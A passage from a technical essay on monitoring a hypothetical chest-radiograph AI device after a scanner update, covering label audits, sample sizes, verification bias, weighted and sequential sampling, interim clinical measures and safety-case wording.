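
At six favorable bounds a year, the manufacturer would need almost 10 years to reach the last row. Long before then, it may have changed the device or the critic so much that the earliest entries are no longer relevant.

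The manufacturer can learn other things from the log sooner. After 40 alarms, of which 8 were harmful, it would know that the share of harmful alarms was probably between 9% and 36%. It could also roughly estimate how often the bound passes a benign shift. If the bound almost never does, the manufacturer may decide to skip it and collect labels right after an alarm.

Adding more hospitals helps less than it seems. If 30 hospitals install the same scanner software, they provide 30 sets of images but only one test of whether that software hides the edge of a collapsed lung. Updates from different manufacturers would be more informative.

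The manufacturer can start the log with earlier scanner updates instead of waiting for new alarms. It can take radiographs from before and after each update, compute the bound as if the diagnoses were unknown, and then count the device's mistakes. It can also do this with pairs of hospitals, using one as the source and the other as the target. For a fair test, it must fix the method before looking at the results and include every past update with usable diagnoses, whether or not the device did well. If none of those updates used strong noise reduction, even a perfect log would be weak evidence about the first update that does.

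## When to require labels, and how many

A log of past bounds takes years to become convincing, but true diagnoses for a sample of the new images measure the device's error directly. This requires a properly drawn sample and correct diagnoses, but no assumption about the shift. Because labeling takes specialists' time, a surveillance plan should state in advance which alarms require labels and how many.

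### When a bound should not stand alone

A manufacturer should collect labels, however low the bound is, in any of these circumstances:

- The cause of the alarm may have changed what the images mean. Unlabeled images cannot reveal such a concept shift. Besides new diagnostic criteria and noise reduction that could erase a lung edge, a possible cause is that radiologists change their view of which signs count as disease, as *Key Technology Considerations in Developing and Deploying Machine Learning Models* notes.
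- The new inputs are outside the range covered in validation, for example because a hospital has started to examine children. No old case shows how the device performs on them.
- A missed case can cause severe harm. The tolerable risk of a wrong acceptance is then small, and doubt about the bound's assumption can easily exceed it.
- The bound is close to the ceiling. If the invented device's bound of 11.4% is too low by just 0.7 points, the shift is harmful.
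- The bound covers only total error, and the disease is rare. Such a bound can hold while the device misses most cases.
- The alarm is the first of its kind. No earlier shift shows whether the assumption tends to hold for this cause. Li and colleagues note that labeled data from several sources could support a worst-case bound under weaker assumptions, but a first alarm comes without such data.

The scanner update could meet all these conditions. The condition about total error is the broadest, because it applies to the invented device after any alarm. A bound on total error could be enough only if the device's mistakes were all about equally harmful, or if the bound came with a separate one on sensitivity.

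Dolin and colleagues also treat a detected shift as the trigger for a separate test of performance, which needs labels.

### The case against labeling after every alarm

If two specialists each spend three minutes on every sampled image, an audit of 760 images takes 76 hours of their time, and one of 5,000 takes 500 hours. If four out of five alarms are benign, most of these audits only confirm that the device still works. A hospital that has to pay for an audit after every alarm may be tempted to make its monitor less sensitive.

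Labels can also arrive too late to help. *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement* gives the example of a model that predicts whether a patient will survive for 30 days. The hospital could check the same predictions against survival at five days, which would provide an earlier warning but measure something slightly different. If the labels are wrong, an audit may fail a good device or pass a bad one.

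These are good reasons to avoid large audits after minor alarms, but they are weaker for the scanner update. If the update has raised the error rate from 8% to 15%, a hospital that takes 200 radiographs a day gets 14 more wrong answers a day, or about 5,100 a year. With a 20% chance that the shift is harmful, the expected number of extra wrong answers is about 1,000 a year if nobody notices the problem in some other way. Finding out takes 76 hours of reading, which is modest by comparison.

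Hospitals with the same scanner software could also share the work, provided the sample includes each of them.

### How many random labels an audit needs

The simplest audit draws images at random from those taken since the update and counts the device's mistakes. Let p₀ be the ceiling and p₁ the error that the device is expected to have. A standard formula gives the number of labels:

n = [zα × √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + zβ × √(p₁(1 − p₁))]² ÷ (p₀ − p₁)²

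The value zα is 2.33 for a 1% risk of accepting a device whose error is exactly at the ceiling, and zβ is 1.28 for a 90% chance of accepting a device whose error is p₁. With a ceiling of 12% and a true error of 8%, the formula gives about 760 labels. An exact calculation gives a similar result, with the device passing if it makes at most 70 mistakes on 760 images.

The critic's bound reached 11.4% at the same 1% risk with 20,000 unlabeled target images and 20,000 labeled source images. The audit needs only 760 target images, which the hospital collects in four days at 200 radiographs a day. Collecting 20,000 takes 100 days, and even the 5,200 that would just bring the bound below the ceiling take 26 days. The bound therefore saves reading time, but it gives an earlier answer only if the labels take more than three weeks to arrive.

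An audit of 760 images can't measure sensitivity precisely, because only about 38 of them will show a collapsed lung. The same formula works for sensitivity if n is the number of true cases. The table assumes a 90% chance of acceptance and a prevalence of 5%.

| What the audit must show | True value | Labels at 1% risk | Labels at 5% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error below 12% | 8% | 760 images | 490 images |
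| Error below 12% | 10% | 3,250 images | 2,110 images |
| Sensitivity above 70% | 80% | 250 cases, in about 5,000 images | 160 cases, in about 3,200 images |
| Sensitivity above 75% | 80% | 920 cases, in about 18,500 images | 600 cases, in about 12,000 images |

The manufacturer's 5-point margin for sensitivity corresponds to the last row. At 1% risk and six minutes per image, the audit would take 1,850 hours of reading. The manufacturer could accept a 5% risk, spread the work over several hospitals or use a more efficient sample. It should not move the floor to 70% just because the audit would take less reading time.

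Halving a margin roughly quadruples the number of labels needed. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* proves that a similar rule is unavoidable when a classifier returns a set of plausible answers that must include the true answer with, say, 90% probability for each class separately. An audit with a fixed number of labels per class needs a number proportional to (log K) ÷ ε² in each of K classes to find the cutoffs to within a tolerance ε. No audit of this type can beat that rate for every possible shift, even with unlimited unlabeled data.

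According to the same paper, an audit with two classes needs at least 42 labeled cases of each class to guarantee 90% reliability per class with 95% confidence. With fewer, the only way to keep that guarantee is to return both answers every time, which makes the audit useless. At 5% prevalence, finding 42 collapsed lungs takes about 840 random images. The invented device's audit needs at least 37 labels to show an error below 12% at 1% risk, even if every answer is correct.

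Random sampling also makes the number of rare cases unpredictable. The paper's simulations used 345 classes and a quota of 91 labels for each. When some classes were ten times as common as others, drawing 345 × 91 cases at random left an average of 59% of the classes without a usable cutoff. For the invented device, 5,000 images contain 250 collapsed lungs on average, but often fewer. To be 95% sure of at least 250, the hospital would need about 5,500 images.

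### Why labeling only flagged images hides misses

A hospital might try to save money by ordering CT scans only for patients whose images the device flags. The device would then have caught every collapsed lung in the sample, so its measured sensitivity would be 100% whether it misses 100 or 400 cases per 10,000 images.

Statisticians call this problem verification bias, and it also affects published studies of medical AI. *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, a systematic review, names it as the main limitation of the evidence. Only 7 of 13 studies checked women with negative screens against a cancer registry, so missed cancers in the other 6 could have gone uncounted.

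Collecting more labels does not correct a biased sample. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) study how to choose among several versions of a classifier using few labels in *When Should We Intervene at Test Time?* They show that if the bias is large enough to make the worse version look better, each additional label makes the wrong choice more likely.

The same happens in an acceptance test. Suppose the invented device's true error is 14%, but the sample contains too few missed cases, so the measured error averages 10%. The device then wrongly passes about 2% of the time with 100 labels, 25% with 760 labels, and 87% with 3,000 labels.

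### Oversampling with weights

A hospital can label some kinds of images more often than others if it corrects for this with inverse-probability weighting. It gives every image a known chance above zero of being selected for labeling, then counts each labeled image as 1 divided by that chance. For example, an image with a one-in-ten chance counts as ten images.

Suppose the device gives each image an internal score, and the hospital divides 10,000 images into three groups. "Near misses" are images that scored just below the threshold for a flag.

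| Group | Images | Chance of selection | Labeled images | Collapsed lungs found | Weighted number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 1,100 | 1 in 4 | 275 | 100 | 400 |
| Near misses | 900 | 1 in 2 | 450 | 40 | 80 |
| Low scores | 8,000 | 1 in 10 | 800 | 2 | 20 |

The weighted sensitivity is 400 ÷ 500, or 80%. Without weights it would be 100 ÷ 142, or 70%. If the other 175 flagged images in the sample are false alarms, the weighted error is 8%, while the unweighted error is 14%, high enough that a good device would fail.

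These 1,525 labels measure sensitivity about as precisely as labels on 2,900 randomly chosen images. Most of the 1,525 are for unflagged images, because the main uncertainty about sensitivity is the number of missed cases.

The gain depends on the scores still indicating where the misses are. If the scanner update has made the device confident that some collapsed lungs are healthy, most misses will be in the low-score group. If 80 of the 100 misses are there, the weighted estimate is still correct on average, but the same 1,525 labels make it only about as precise as 1,400 random ones would. If the hospital had labeled no low-scoring images, it would have overlooked all of those misses.

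In the low-score group, two misses in 800 images give an estimate of 20 among 8,000, but the 99% upper limit is about 84. An exact or simulated confidence limit is safer than a normal approximation, which can be misleading when the estimate depends so heavily on so few cases.

In *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling*, Marsigli and Lopez de Haro (2026) tested a similar design on six datasets. They divided the cases into groups and, within each group, sampled cases with suspicious scores more often. On a private dataset where the classifier was wrong on 0.44% of cases, 500 labels chosen this way were as informative as about 3,200 random ones. On credit default data, where errors were much more common, 500 labels were as informative as only about 710 random ones.

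On a small breast cancer dataset, sampling by score alone was slightly worse than random sampling. Adding the groups made it 1.65 times as efficient. Marsigli and Lopez de Haro warn that the method can lose its advantage if the scores predict the errors very poorly. A hospital cannot rule out that possibility after a shift alarm.

*An AI-powered Tool for Central Bank Business Liaisons* (2025) reports a simulation that used text rather than patient data. Compared with random sampling, taking 60 items from each of ten score bands reduced the spread of the estimated sensitivity from 3.4 to 1.4 points.

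*Operational performance of the 2023 World Heart Federation screening criteria* used a design of this type to check a screening test for rheumatic heart disease in children. All children with a positive screen had a confirmatory heart ultrasound, but only a stratified random sample of those with a negative screen did. The researchers filled in the missing diagnoses statistically, using the screening result and facts such as age and weight, and repeated this 70 times to reflect the uncertainty. Their correction relies on a model of who has the disease, whereas weighting relies only on the known chances of selection.

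### Stopping early

A hospital must choose its rule for stopping in advance, but it can leave the number of labels open. If it checks an ordinary 760-image test every day and stops at the first favorable result, the risk of a wrong acceptance exceeds 1%.

The sequential probability ratio test, which the statistician Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s, avoids this problem. For the invented device, it compares an error of 12% with an error of 8%:

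1. The score starts at zero.
2. Each correct answer adds 0.044, which is ln(0.92 ÷ 0.88).
3. Each mistake subtracts 0.405, so it cancels about nine correct answers.
4. If the score reaches 4.61, the device passes. If it falls to −2.30, the audit ends without acceptance.

With these limits, a device whose error is 12% or more passes at most 1% of the time, and one whose error is 8% passes at least 90% of the time. At 8% error, the audit needs about 460 labels on average, compared with 760 for the fixed audit. If the error has doubled to 16%, it usually ends after about 90 labels. Some audits, however, can need more labels than the fixed one.

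Even a fixed audit can stop once the remaining labels cannot change the result. After the 71st mistake, the invented device cannot pass, so further labels only refine the estimate of its error rate. Zhang and colleagues tested this idea when choosing among four versions of an image classifier. Stopping when no other version could overtake the leader took 140 labels, while a rule that waited for high confidence took 393. Accuracy was almost the same, at about 59.4%.

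That saving does not carry over fully to an acceptance test. When choosing between two versions, stopping while they still look similar does little harm. But a hospital that stops while the device's error could still be above 12% has not shown that the device is acceptable. In one comparison from the same experiments, even 75 labels left a 24% to 39% chance of choosing the worse version.

Old labels can also mislead. In another experiment, the team reversed which answers were correct without changing the classifiers' predictions. A method that relied on its old labels collected no new ones, and its accuracy fell from 72% to 23%. Giving old labels less weight raised accuracy to 68%. The hospital should therefore start a new count after the scanner update, using only images taken since then.

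If the hospital has a specific theory about the shift, it can test it as labels arrive. *Anytime-Valid Confirmation of Label-Shift Corrections* (2026) presents a method for testing a correction proposed in advance, such as one that accounts for collapsed lungs becoming more common. The test needs no preset sample size, but it assumes that each diagnosis still looks the same, so it suits a change in patients but not new scanner software.

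### Combining true and synthetic labels

Another way to reduce the number of labels needed is to have a second model predict the diagnoses of the unlabeled images, then use a small number of true labels to correct its mistakes. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026) apply this idea to a deployed classifier in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*. They call the second model's predictions synthetic labels.

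The estimated error for each period is:

η × A + B − η × C

- A is how often the device disagrees with the synthetic labels on the unlabeled images.
- B is how often the device is wrong on the images with true labels.
- C is how often the device disagrees with the synthetic labels on those same images.
- η sets how much the estimate relies on the synthetic labels. At zero, it uses only the true ones.

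Suppose a hospital has 500 images with true labels and 20,000 without. The device disagrees with the second model on 9% of the unlabeled images and 9.6% of the labeled ones, and it is wrong on 8.4% of the labeled ones. With η = 1, the estimated error rate is 9% + 8.4% − 9.6% = 7.8%. The labeled sample happened to have a slightly higher disagreement rate than the unlabeled images, so its error rate is probably slightly high too, and the formula lowers the estimate to adjust for this.

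The estimate is correct on average even if the second model is inaccurate. The labeled and unlabeled images come from the same patients and period, so A and C have the same expected value and cancel out on average. That leaves B, whose expected value is the true error. For example, if the second model called every image healthy, the device would disagree with it on every flagged image in both groups, which would add random variation to the estimate but no bias.

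This guarantee therefore needs no assumption about the synthetic labels, unlike the critic's bound and the label-free methods that predict errors. It requires that the images to label are chosen at random, that their true labels are correct, and that η is chosen before anyone looks at the current period's data.

The method saves more labels when the second model is better at flagging the device's mistakes. Suppose the device's error is 8%, and the second model disagrees with it on 9% of images, including three quarters of its mistakes. With the best value of η and a large pool of unlabeled images, the 760 labels could fall to roughly 420. If the second model flags only a quarter of the mistakes, the saving is about 3%. A model trained on old radiographs could easily miss the same hidden collapsed lungs as the device, so a hospital should not count on the larger saving after the scanner update.

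### Results and a reversed test

Zhang and colleagues built their monitor to detect harm and compared it with Podkopaev and Ramdas's labels-only detector and with a detector that used no labels. At each time step, the monitor received one true label and 15 unlabeled cases.

In the first test, the images gradually became noisier and the classifier's average error passed the limit at step 600. The new monitor raised an alarm at about step 760 and the labels-only detector at about step 800. The detector without labels never raised an alarm. When the new monitor used the classifier's own confidence instead of the second model, it raised an alarm at about step 760, compared with 790 for the labels-only detector.

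The team also monitored a language model that answered questions. Its average error passed the limit at step 280, and the alarms came at about steps 500 and 530. Better synthetic labels made the alarm come earlier, on average at step 509 when the weakest of five models supplied them and at step 450 when the strongest did.

These are moderate reductions of 30 to 40 true labels out of 190 to 250. Most of the tests also allowed a 25% risk of a false alarm, compared with 1% in the invented device's audit, and none used medical images. The method can also be slower than using true labels alone. Its estimates can range from −η to 1 + η instead of from 0 to 1, which widens the confidence limits unless the synthetic labels reduce the variation enough to compensate.

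Like the labels-only detector, the monitor is designed around the assumption that the device is fine. To use the same estimate to accept the device, the manufacturer would instead assume that the error is too high and compute an upper limit on it. The device would pass once that limit fell below 12%.

In the example with 500 true labels, the one-sided 99% upper limit is about 10.2% with the synthetic labels and 11.3% without them, so the device passes either way. Both figures use a normal approximation and assume a single look at the data, and a limit that stays valid at every look would be higher. Zhang and colleagues did not test the reversed version of their monitor, but the inequality behind it bounds the average from both sides, so it can also give an upper limit.

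*Active Multiple-Prediction-Powered Inference* (Brawand, Peterson and colleagues, 2026) combines synthetic labels with weighted sampling. For each case, the method selects which of several models to use, and it collects true labels more often when the models seem unreliable. It divides each correction by the case's chance of being labeled, so the estimate remains correct on average.

They tested it on three healthcare tasks, such as estimating how many patients in a dataset had an underactive thyroid. The confidence intervals were 10% to 40% narrower than those of similar methods that use only one model, at least when the budget was tight. A method with 10% narrower intervals needs about a fifth fewer labels to reach the same width.

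The method first needs labeled cases to estimate where the models are unreliable, and Brawand and colleagues warn that a later shift can make these estimates obsolete. Poor estimates can also leave some patient groups with too few labels and hide a decline in the models' performance on those groups. A hospital that uses the method after an alarm should therefore give every image a minimum chance of being selected for labeling and check each important group separately.

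The labels from an audit can also show where a device fails. In *Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift*, Zhou, Fathony and colleagues (2026) use part of a small labeled sample to train a model that predicts when an existing classifier will be wrong, and keep the rest for calibration. A manufacturer that did the same would need to keep the images for its acceptance test separate from those used for training.

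### When the labels are wrong

The sample sizes above assume perfect labels. Suppose 3% of the labels are wrong, independently of the device's mistakes. A device with an 8% error rate then appears to have a 10.5% error rate, because the audit counts some of its correct answers as mistakes. With 760 labels, the device passes the audit about 13% of the time instead of 90%. Raising that chance back to 90% would take about 6,000 labels.

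Labeling errors distort measured sensitivity even more when a disease is rare. If readers wrongly see a collapsed lung in 1% of healthy patients, they add 95 false cases to the 500 real ones per 10,000 images. The device will correctly leave most of the false cases unflagged, but these count as misses, so its measured sensitivity falls from 80% to 68%.

Label errors that match the device's own errors are more dangerous, because they can hide a harmful shift. In the harmful world, where the new scanner software hides some collapsed lungs and makes skin folds look like collapsed lungs, the true error is 14% and the sensitivity is 20%. If the same processed images mislead radiologists in the same way, the audit gives an error of 8% and a sensitivity of 80%, as in validation.

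According to *Reference Standards in Artificial Intelligence Detection of Apical Periodontitis*, 33 of 44 dental AI studies treated a human reading of the same image as the truth, and one more did not clearly state the source of its labels. In jawbones from cadavers, where researchers could check the tissue, readers detected 16% of the diseased roots on a single X-ray film and 89% on a three-dimensional scan.

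For the scanner update, the labels should therefore come from something other than the processed radiograph. CT is the best source, but it exposes patients to more radiation, so a hospital cannot order it for thousands of randomly chosen people just to audit a device. If the scanner keeps its raw measurements, the hospital can process them with the old software and show those images to the readers. It can also give the readers any CT scans and later radiographs that the patients had for other reasons. These CT scans cannot replace the audit, because the patients who had them are not a random sample.

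Readers should not see the device's answer, since it may influence them. In the heart disease study, at least two members of a seven-person panel read each ultrasound without knowing the screening result, and a third settled any disagreement. The manufacturer also needs a rule for cases that remain unclear. A strict rule is to count them all as mistakes, so if 20 of the 760 images are unresolved, the device passes only if it makes at most 50 mistakes on the other 740.

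If no reliable source of truth exists, the audit measures agreement. *The American Society for Microbiology collaboration with the CDC* recommends then reporting "positive agreement" and "negative agreement", because the terms "sensitivity" and "specificity" could mislead. For the invented device, a high rate of agreement with readers would still be useful evidence, but it would not show that the new software had preserved the signs of a collapsed lung.

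### When treatment changes the answer

A device can also change the outcomes that people later use to judge it. *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* gives the example of a model that predicts HIV infection so that doctors can offer preventive drugs. If the drugs work, the patients stay healthy and the model's warnings look like false alarms, so the model appears worse as it helps prevent more infections.

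The problem is smaller for the invented device because it detects a condition that is already present, but it remains. Suppose patients have CT scans a day after the radiograph. By then, treatment has re-expanded the lungs of 100 of the 400 patients whose collapsed lungs the device found. The scans show no collapsed lung in these patients, so the audit counts them as false alarms. Measured sensitivity falls from 80% to 75%, and measured error rises from 8% to 9%. If 50 of the 100 missed cases have also healed on their own, the audit does not count them as misses, and measured sensitivity rises to 86%.

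The label must therefore describe the patient at the time of the radiograph. A scan taken within an hour or two of the radiograph and before any treatment is suitable. Readers should know when any later scan was taken and what treatment came before it.

For devices that predict future events, one remedy is to hide the output for randomly selected patients and see what happens to them. This gives an undistorted measurement, but is ethically difficult once the device is part of normal care, because those patients may lose a benefit. A hospital can instead monitor overall patient outcomes, although these also depend on how well its treatments work. For the invented device, the hospital can avoid both methods by having readers work from images and records made before treatment.

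## Running the device while evidence is gathered

An audit takes days or weeks, and the hospital has to decide whether to keep using the device in the meantime. Even with the same evidence, using it for two more weeks while specialists label images is a different decision from using it indefinitely, because a mistake would last two weeks rather than until someone happens to notice it.

### Comparing the outcomes

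Suppose a hospital takes 200 chest radiographs on each of ten working days, and 100 of the 2,000 images show a collapsed lung. Doctors act on the hypothetical device's flags and only glance at the other images.

- With a working device, they find 80 of the 100 cases in time. The glance adds nothing, because the cases the device misses are faint.
- If the hospital suspends the device, the doctors read every image carefully and find 70.
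- If the scanner update has badly degraded the device, they find 50. The device flags 20, and the glance catches 30 obvious ones.

If p is the chance that the shift is harmful, continuing finds this many cases on average:

80 × (1 − p) + 50 × p = 80 − 30p

This is more than 70 if p is below one third. The general formula for the threshold is:

(found with a working device − found without it) ÷ (found with a working device − found with a degraded one)

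Suspending a working device can harm patients. In *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, a study of 463,094 women in Germany, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 5.7 without it. The radiologists chose when to use the AI, so the two groups of women may have differed in other ways. If the AI caused the difference, suspending it while 10,000 women attend screening would leave about 10 more cancers undetected in that round.

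### Two weeks or a year

The next table extends the example to a year of 26 two-week periods and shows how many more or fewer cases the hospital finds than if it suspended the device all year. It assumes that an audit takes two weeks and always gives the right answer, and that the hospital then uses the device only if it works.

| Policy | 20% chance of a harmful shift | 40% chance of a harmful shift |
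|---|---|---|
| Continue all year without labels | 104 more | 52 fewer |
| Continue for two weeks, then let labels decide | 204 more | 148 more |
| Suspend for two weeks, then let labels decide | 200 more | 150 more |

Whether the hospital continues or suspends use of the device during the audit changes the total by only 4 cases in one column and 2 in the other. Compared with continuing all year without labels, the audit adds about 100 cases in the first column and 200 in the second. A real audit is sometimes wrong, which would reduce these gains, but doing the audit still matters far more than what the hospital does while waiting for it.

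### How the threshold moves

The one-third threshold depends on how the hospital uses the device.

| Situation | Working device | No device | Degraded device | Continuing is better if the chance of harm is below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors glance at unflagged images | 80 | 70 | 50 | 33% |
| Doctors read every image, but relax a little | 85 | 70 | 65 | 75% |
| False alarms count as harm | 73 | 67 | 40 | 18% |
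| Device acts alone | 80 | 70 | 20 | 17% |

If doctors read every image as carefully as they would without the device, they find at least 70 cases even when it has failed. Continuing is therefore better by this measure, whatever the chance of harm. But doctors may look less closely at images that the device has not flagged. The second row assumes that they miss 5 of those 70 cases as a result.

The third row again assumes that doctors only glance at unflagged images. It also subtracts one twentieth of a case for each false alarm, because a false alarm may lead to an unnecessary scan or a delay for someone else. It assumes 140 false alarms with a working device, 200 with a degraded one and 60 with no device. If each false alarm counted as one eighth of a missed case, even a working device would be no better than none.

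False alarms can be a large part of the harm caused by a shift. *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness* applied a sepsis model trained on intensive care patients from 2008 to 2010 to patients from 2017 to 2019. Compared with the earlier period, for every 100 patients, the model missed 1 more of the 11 with sepsis and raised 7 more false alarms among the 89 without it.

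In the last row, nobody looks at the unflagged images, so no doctor catches the obvious cases that a degraded device misses.

### What a favorable bound adds

A favorable bound can lower the estimated chance that the shift is harmful. If 20% of alarms with this kind of cause turn out to involve harmful shifts, that chance is already below one third, and continuing to use the device for two weeks is the better choice even without a bound.

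The bound matters more if the scanner update included new noise reduction and the chance of harm is, say, 50%. If the bound passes 60% of benign shifts and 5% of harmful ones, a favorable result lowers the chance of harm to 8%. If it passes 25% of harmful shifts instead, the chance falls to 29%. Both figures are below one third, but only 8% is low enough for a device that acts alone, and the published tests of such bounds cannot show which figure is right. A cautious manufacturer would use 29%, because the bound limits total error while this comparison counts missed cases.

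If the bound passes only 10% of benign shifts, the chance of harm after a favorable result is 33% or 71%, so the result gives no reason to keep using the device.

The bound also has to be ready in time. One hospital would need 100 days to collect enough images for the 11.4% bound, but ten hospitals with the same update could collect them, plus some for training the critic, in about 12 working days. Until then, the hospitals have to decide whether to keep using the device based on the cause of the shift and whatever restrictions they can put in place.

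A favorable bound can therefore support keeping the device in use briefly, when a mistake would affect about 20 cases at each hospital. If a hospital relied on the same bound for a year, a mistake could affect as many as 520.

### Why a better average is not proof

At a 30% chance of harm, continuing to use the device finds 71 cases on average and suspending it finds 70. Continuing is slightly better for patients, but a manufacturer that wrote "the device performs as intended" would have a 30% chance of being wrong. The comparison shows which choice is better given what people know, but it doesn't establish that the device is acceptable, which is the manufacturer's duty. The manufacturer also has a financial interest in a low estimate of the chance of harm (p), so a reviewer should not simply accept its figure.

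The FDA's *Factors to Consider Regarding Benefit-Risk in Medical Device Product Availability* (2016) is non-binding guidance on devices that may fail to meet a requirement. The factors it lists include the size of the benefit, the uncertainty of the evidence, and whether patients are better off with or without the device. If the benefit is high, the risk is low and patients have no suitable alternative, the agency is more likely to accept continued use while the manufacturer works on a lasting correction.

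In one of the guidance's illustrative examples, a manufacturer left a faulty implant, coated to prevent blood clots, on the market and warned its users, because withdrawing it would have meant canceling hundreds of operations. In another, a pregnancy test gave too many false positives, and the manufacturer withdrew the affected lots because women could easily buy another test. Both manufacturers still had to report what they did to the FDA. Permission to keep using the invented device would likewise not remove any of its manufacturer's duties.

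### Interim measures

**Second reading** protects patients whose collapsed lungs the device misses. A radiologist reads every image from the updated scanners that the device doesn't flag. In the example, continuing is then better as long as the chance of harm is below 75%, up from 33% without second reading. Even at a 50% chance of harm, continuing would be better, and no error bound would be needed to justify it.

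Lehnen, Polenske and colleagues (2026), in *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, describe an arrangement that protects especially well against a failing device. Two people read every mammogram, and the AI could only add cases to those that a consensus conference reviewed. If an AI used this way fails, the two readers' findings remain, and extra false alarms mainly take up the conference's time.

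Second reading is weaker when doctors trust the device too much. *Safety design guidelines for clinician–AI interaction in computer-aided diagnosis systems* points out that safety arguments about the AI itself do not fully cover how clinicians work with it. Second reading also fails if the new scanner software hides the edge of the lung from doctors as well as from the device. The doctors would then find fewer than 70 cases on their own, and suspending the device would not help. The hospital would have to return to the old image processing.

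**Excluding the updated scanner** protects against a fault that affects only its images and keeps the device available for the other scanners. If one scanner in five has the new software and the shift is benign, exclusion means missing 2 cases in two weeks that the device would have found, compared with 10 under full suspension. Differences between machines can be large. Kelly and colleagues found that their breast screening AI would have recalled 10.9% of women imaged on a newer model of one manufacturer's machine and 6.3% of those imaged on an older model. *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices* reports similar variation across manufacturers. Exclusion does not help if the hospital has misjudged the cause, for example if its patients have changed too. A hospital can also exclude a group of patients, such as children.

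Changing the device's threshold helps if the device still ranks images well but flags too many or too few. After Kelly and colleagues raised the threshold, the AI's recall rate fell to 6.7% at one screening service, but only to 10% at the other. The first human reader recalled 4.7% at both. Results also varied so much from week to week that drift was hard to see. A new threshold cannot restore signs of disease that the scanner software has removed. It also changes the device's outputs, so the manufacturer has to recompute the bound and may need permission for the change.

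**Notice to users** protects against misplaced trust. In another FDA example, a radiation therapy device was more likely than other treatments to damage healthy tissue in an identifiable group of patients, and the manufacturer added a warning about that group. A notice for the invented device could tell doctors not to be reassured when the device doesn't flag an image from an updated scanner. A notice works only if busy people read and remember it, so it should not be the only measure.

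A fixed end date prevents a temporary permission from becoming permanent. In the guidance's example of a drug delivery system, the manufacturer agreed to correct its quality violations by a set date, contact every user every 90 days and send the agency quarterly reports. For the invented device, use on the updated scanners should end on the set date, even if the audit is late, unless labels have shown that the device is acceptable.

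### A hospital that switched its alerts off

In April 2020, the University of Michigan's hospital paused alerts from the Epic Sepsis Model, which warns staff that a patient may have sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The hospital had admitted its first COVID-19 patient three to four weeks earlier, and nurses were reporting that they received too many alerts.

Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, later counted the alerts at Michigan and other hospitals. They compared a week shortly before the first COVID-19 cases with a week that came three weeks after them. The number of patients fell by 35%, but daily alerts rose by 43%, from 953 to 1,363. The share of patients with an alert rose from 9% to 21%.

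The study did not measure the model's accuracy. Hospitals had canceled planned operations, so the remaining patients were sicker, and many of the extra alerts may have been correct. Michigan therefore acted without proof that the model had become worse. If it had waited for labels to show a higher error rate, nurses would have had to handle the extra alerts during an emergency. Wong and colleagues conclude that hospitals must be able to assess and disable AI alerts quickly.

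Recall statistics provide little evidence about drift. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Fraser and Caiani, 2026) found that manufacturers had recalled 43 of 903 AI devices, after a median of 458 days. The American Hospital Association's *Keep an Eye on Clinical Validation Gaps in AI-Enabled Medical Devices* describes a study that linked 60 of 950 devices to 182 recalls, most often because of diagnostic or measurement errors. About 43% of those recalls came within a year of authorization, which suggests that many of the faults were present from the start. Neither source reports how many recalls followed a change in inputs.

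### Writing the justification as a safety argument

Engineers in fields such as aviation write a safety case (also called an assurance case) to justify using a system. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) define it in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* as a documented argument that a system is acceptably safe in a given context. The argument consists of claims, evidence and the reasoning that connects them. They want the evidence to be independent, recent, reproducible and representative, and to cover the conditions of use. The critic's bound does not meet all of these criteria, because all of its labels come from before the scanner update.

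*Towards Developing Safety Assurance Cases for Learning-Enabled Medical Cyber-Physical Systems* (2022) presents a safety argument for an artificial pancreas that uses machine learning to predict glucose levels. According to the paper, FDA guidance suggests including safety arguments in applications for new devices.

Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, built their argument around specific dangers. They defined four hazardous decisions in treating sepsis, such as leaving very low blood pressure untreated, and counted them in past hospital records. Doctors had made such decisions at 2.2% of 984,269 points in treatment. An AI retrained to avoid these decisions recommended them 12% less often than doctors had made them. For each danger, the team listed the evidence and the remaining doubts, such as disagreement among experts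 over the cutoff for low blood pressure. They call their approach necessary but not sufficient. A manufacturer could use the same format for the invented device, listing "a large collapsed lung goes unflagged overnight" as one danger.

A good safety argument also lists its defeaters, which are facts or events that would weaken or invalidate a claim. In *Defeater Cards*, Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2026) give the example of unexpected turbulence higher up, which would undermine the claim that a drone can fly safely in the current wind. They drew on 46 papers to derive 16 criteria for documenting defeaters. The record should include who raised the defeater, what it assumes, where it applies, what should trigger a new review and what risk remains. They also recommend keeping rejected objections, so that if colleagues dismissed an engineer's warning about noise reduction, a reviewer can see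 why. They have tried the format on only two systems so far.

A shift alarm is a reason to doubt the original safety argument for the hypothetical device, because that argument assumed that current images resemble the validation images. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* describes systems in which monitoring triggers an update of the safety argument and a new evaluation.

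### An unsound and a sound wording

Suppose ten hospitals installed the new scanner software on June 1, and the manufacturer has an error bound by June 17. The table shows two ways to justify keeping the device in use.

| Part | Unsound wording | Sound wording |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | The shift is benign, and the device remains safe and effective. | From June 17 to July 1, using the device on updated scanners, with a radiologist reading every unflagged image, should find more collapsed lungs than suspending it. |
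| Evidence | A statistical analysis shows with 99% confidence that the error is below 12%. | We put the chance of a harmful shift at 50% before computing the bound and at up to 29% after it. With second reading, continuing is better below 75%. The bound on total error is 11.4%, which allows many missed cases. Nobody has measured sensitivity on the new images. |
| Assumption | None stated. | The true diagnoses differ from the device's answers no more than the critic's answers do. Radiologists can see collapsed lungs on the new images and read them almost as carefully as they would without the device. |
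| Defeaters | None stated. | The scanner manufacturer reports that the software can remove thin lines. The device misses 20 or more of the first 50 collapsed lungs in the random audit. A hospital cannot staff the second reading. Any of these ends use on the affected scanners. |
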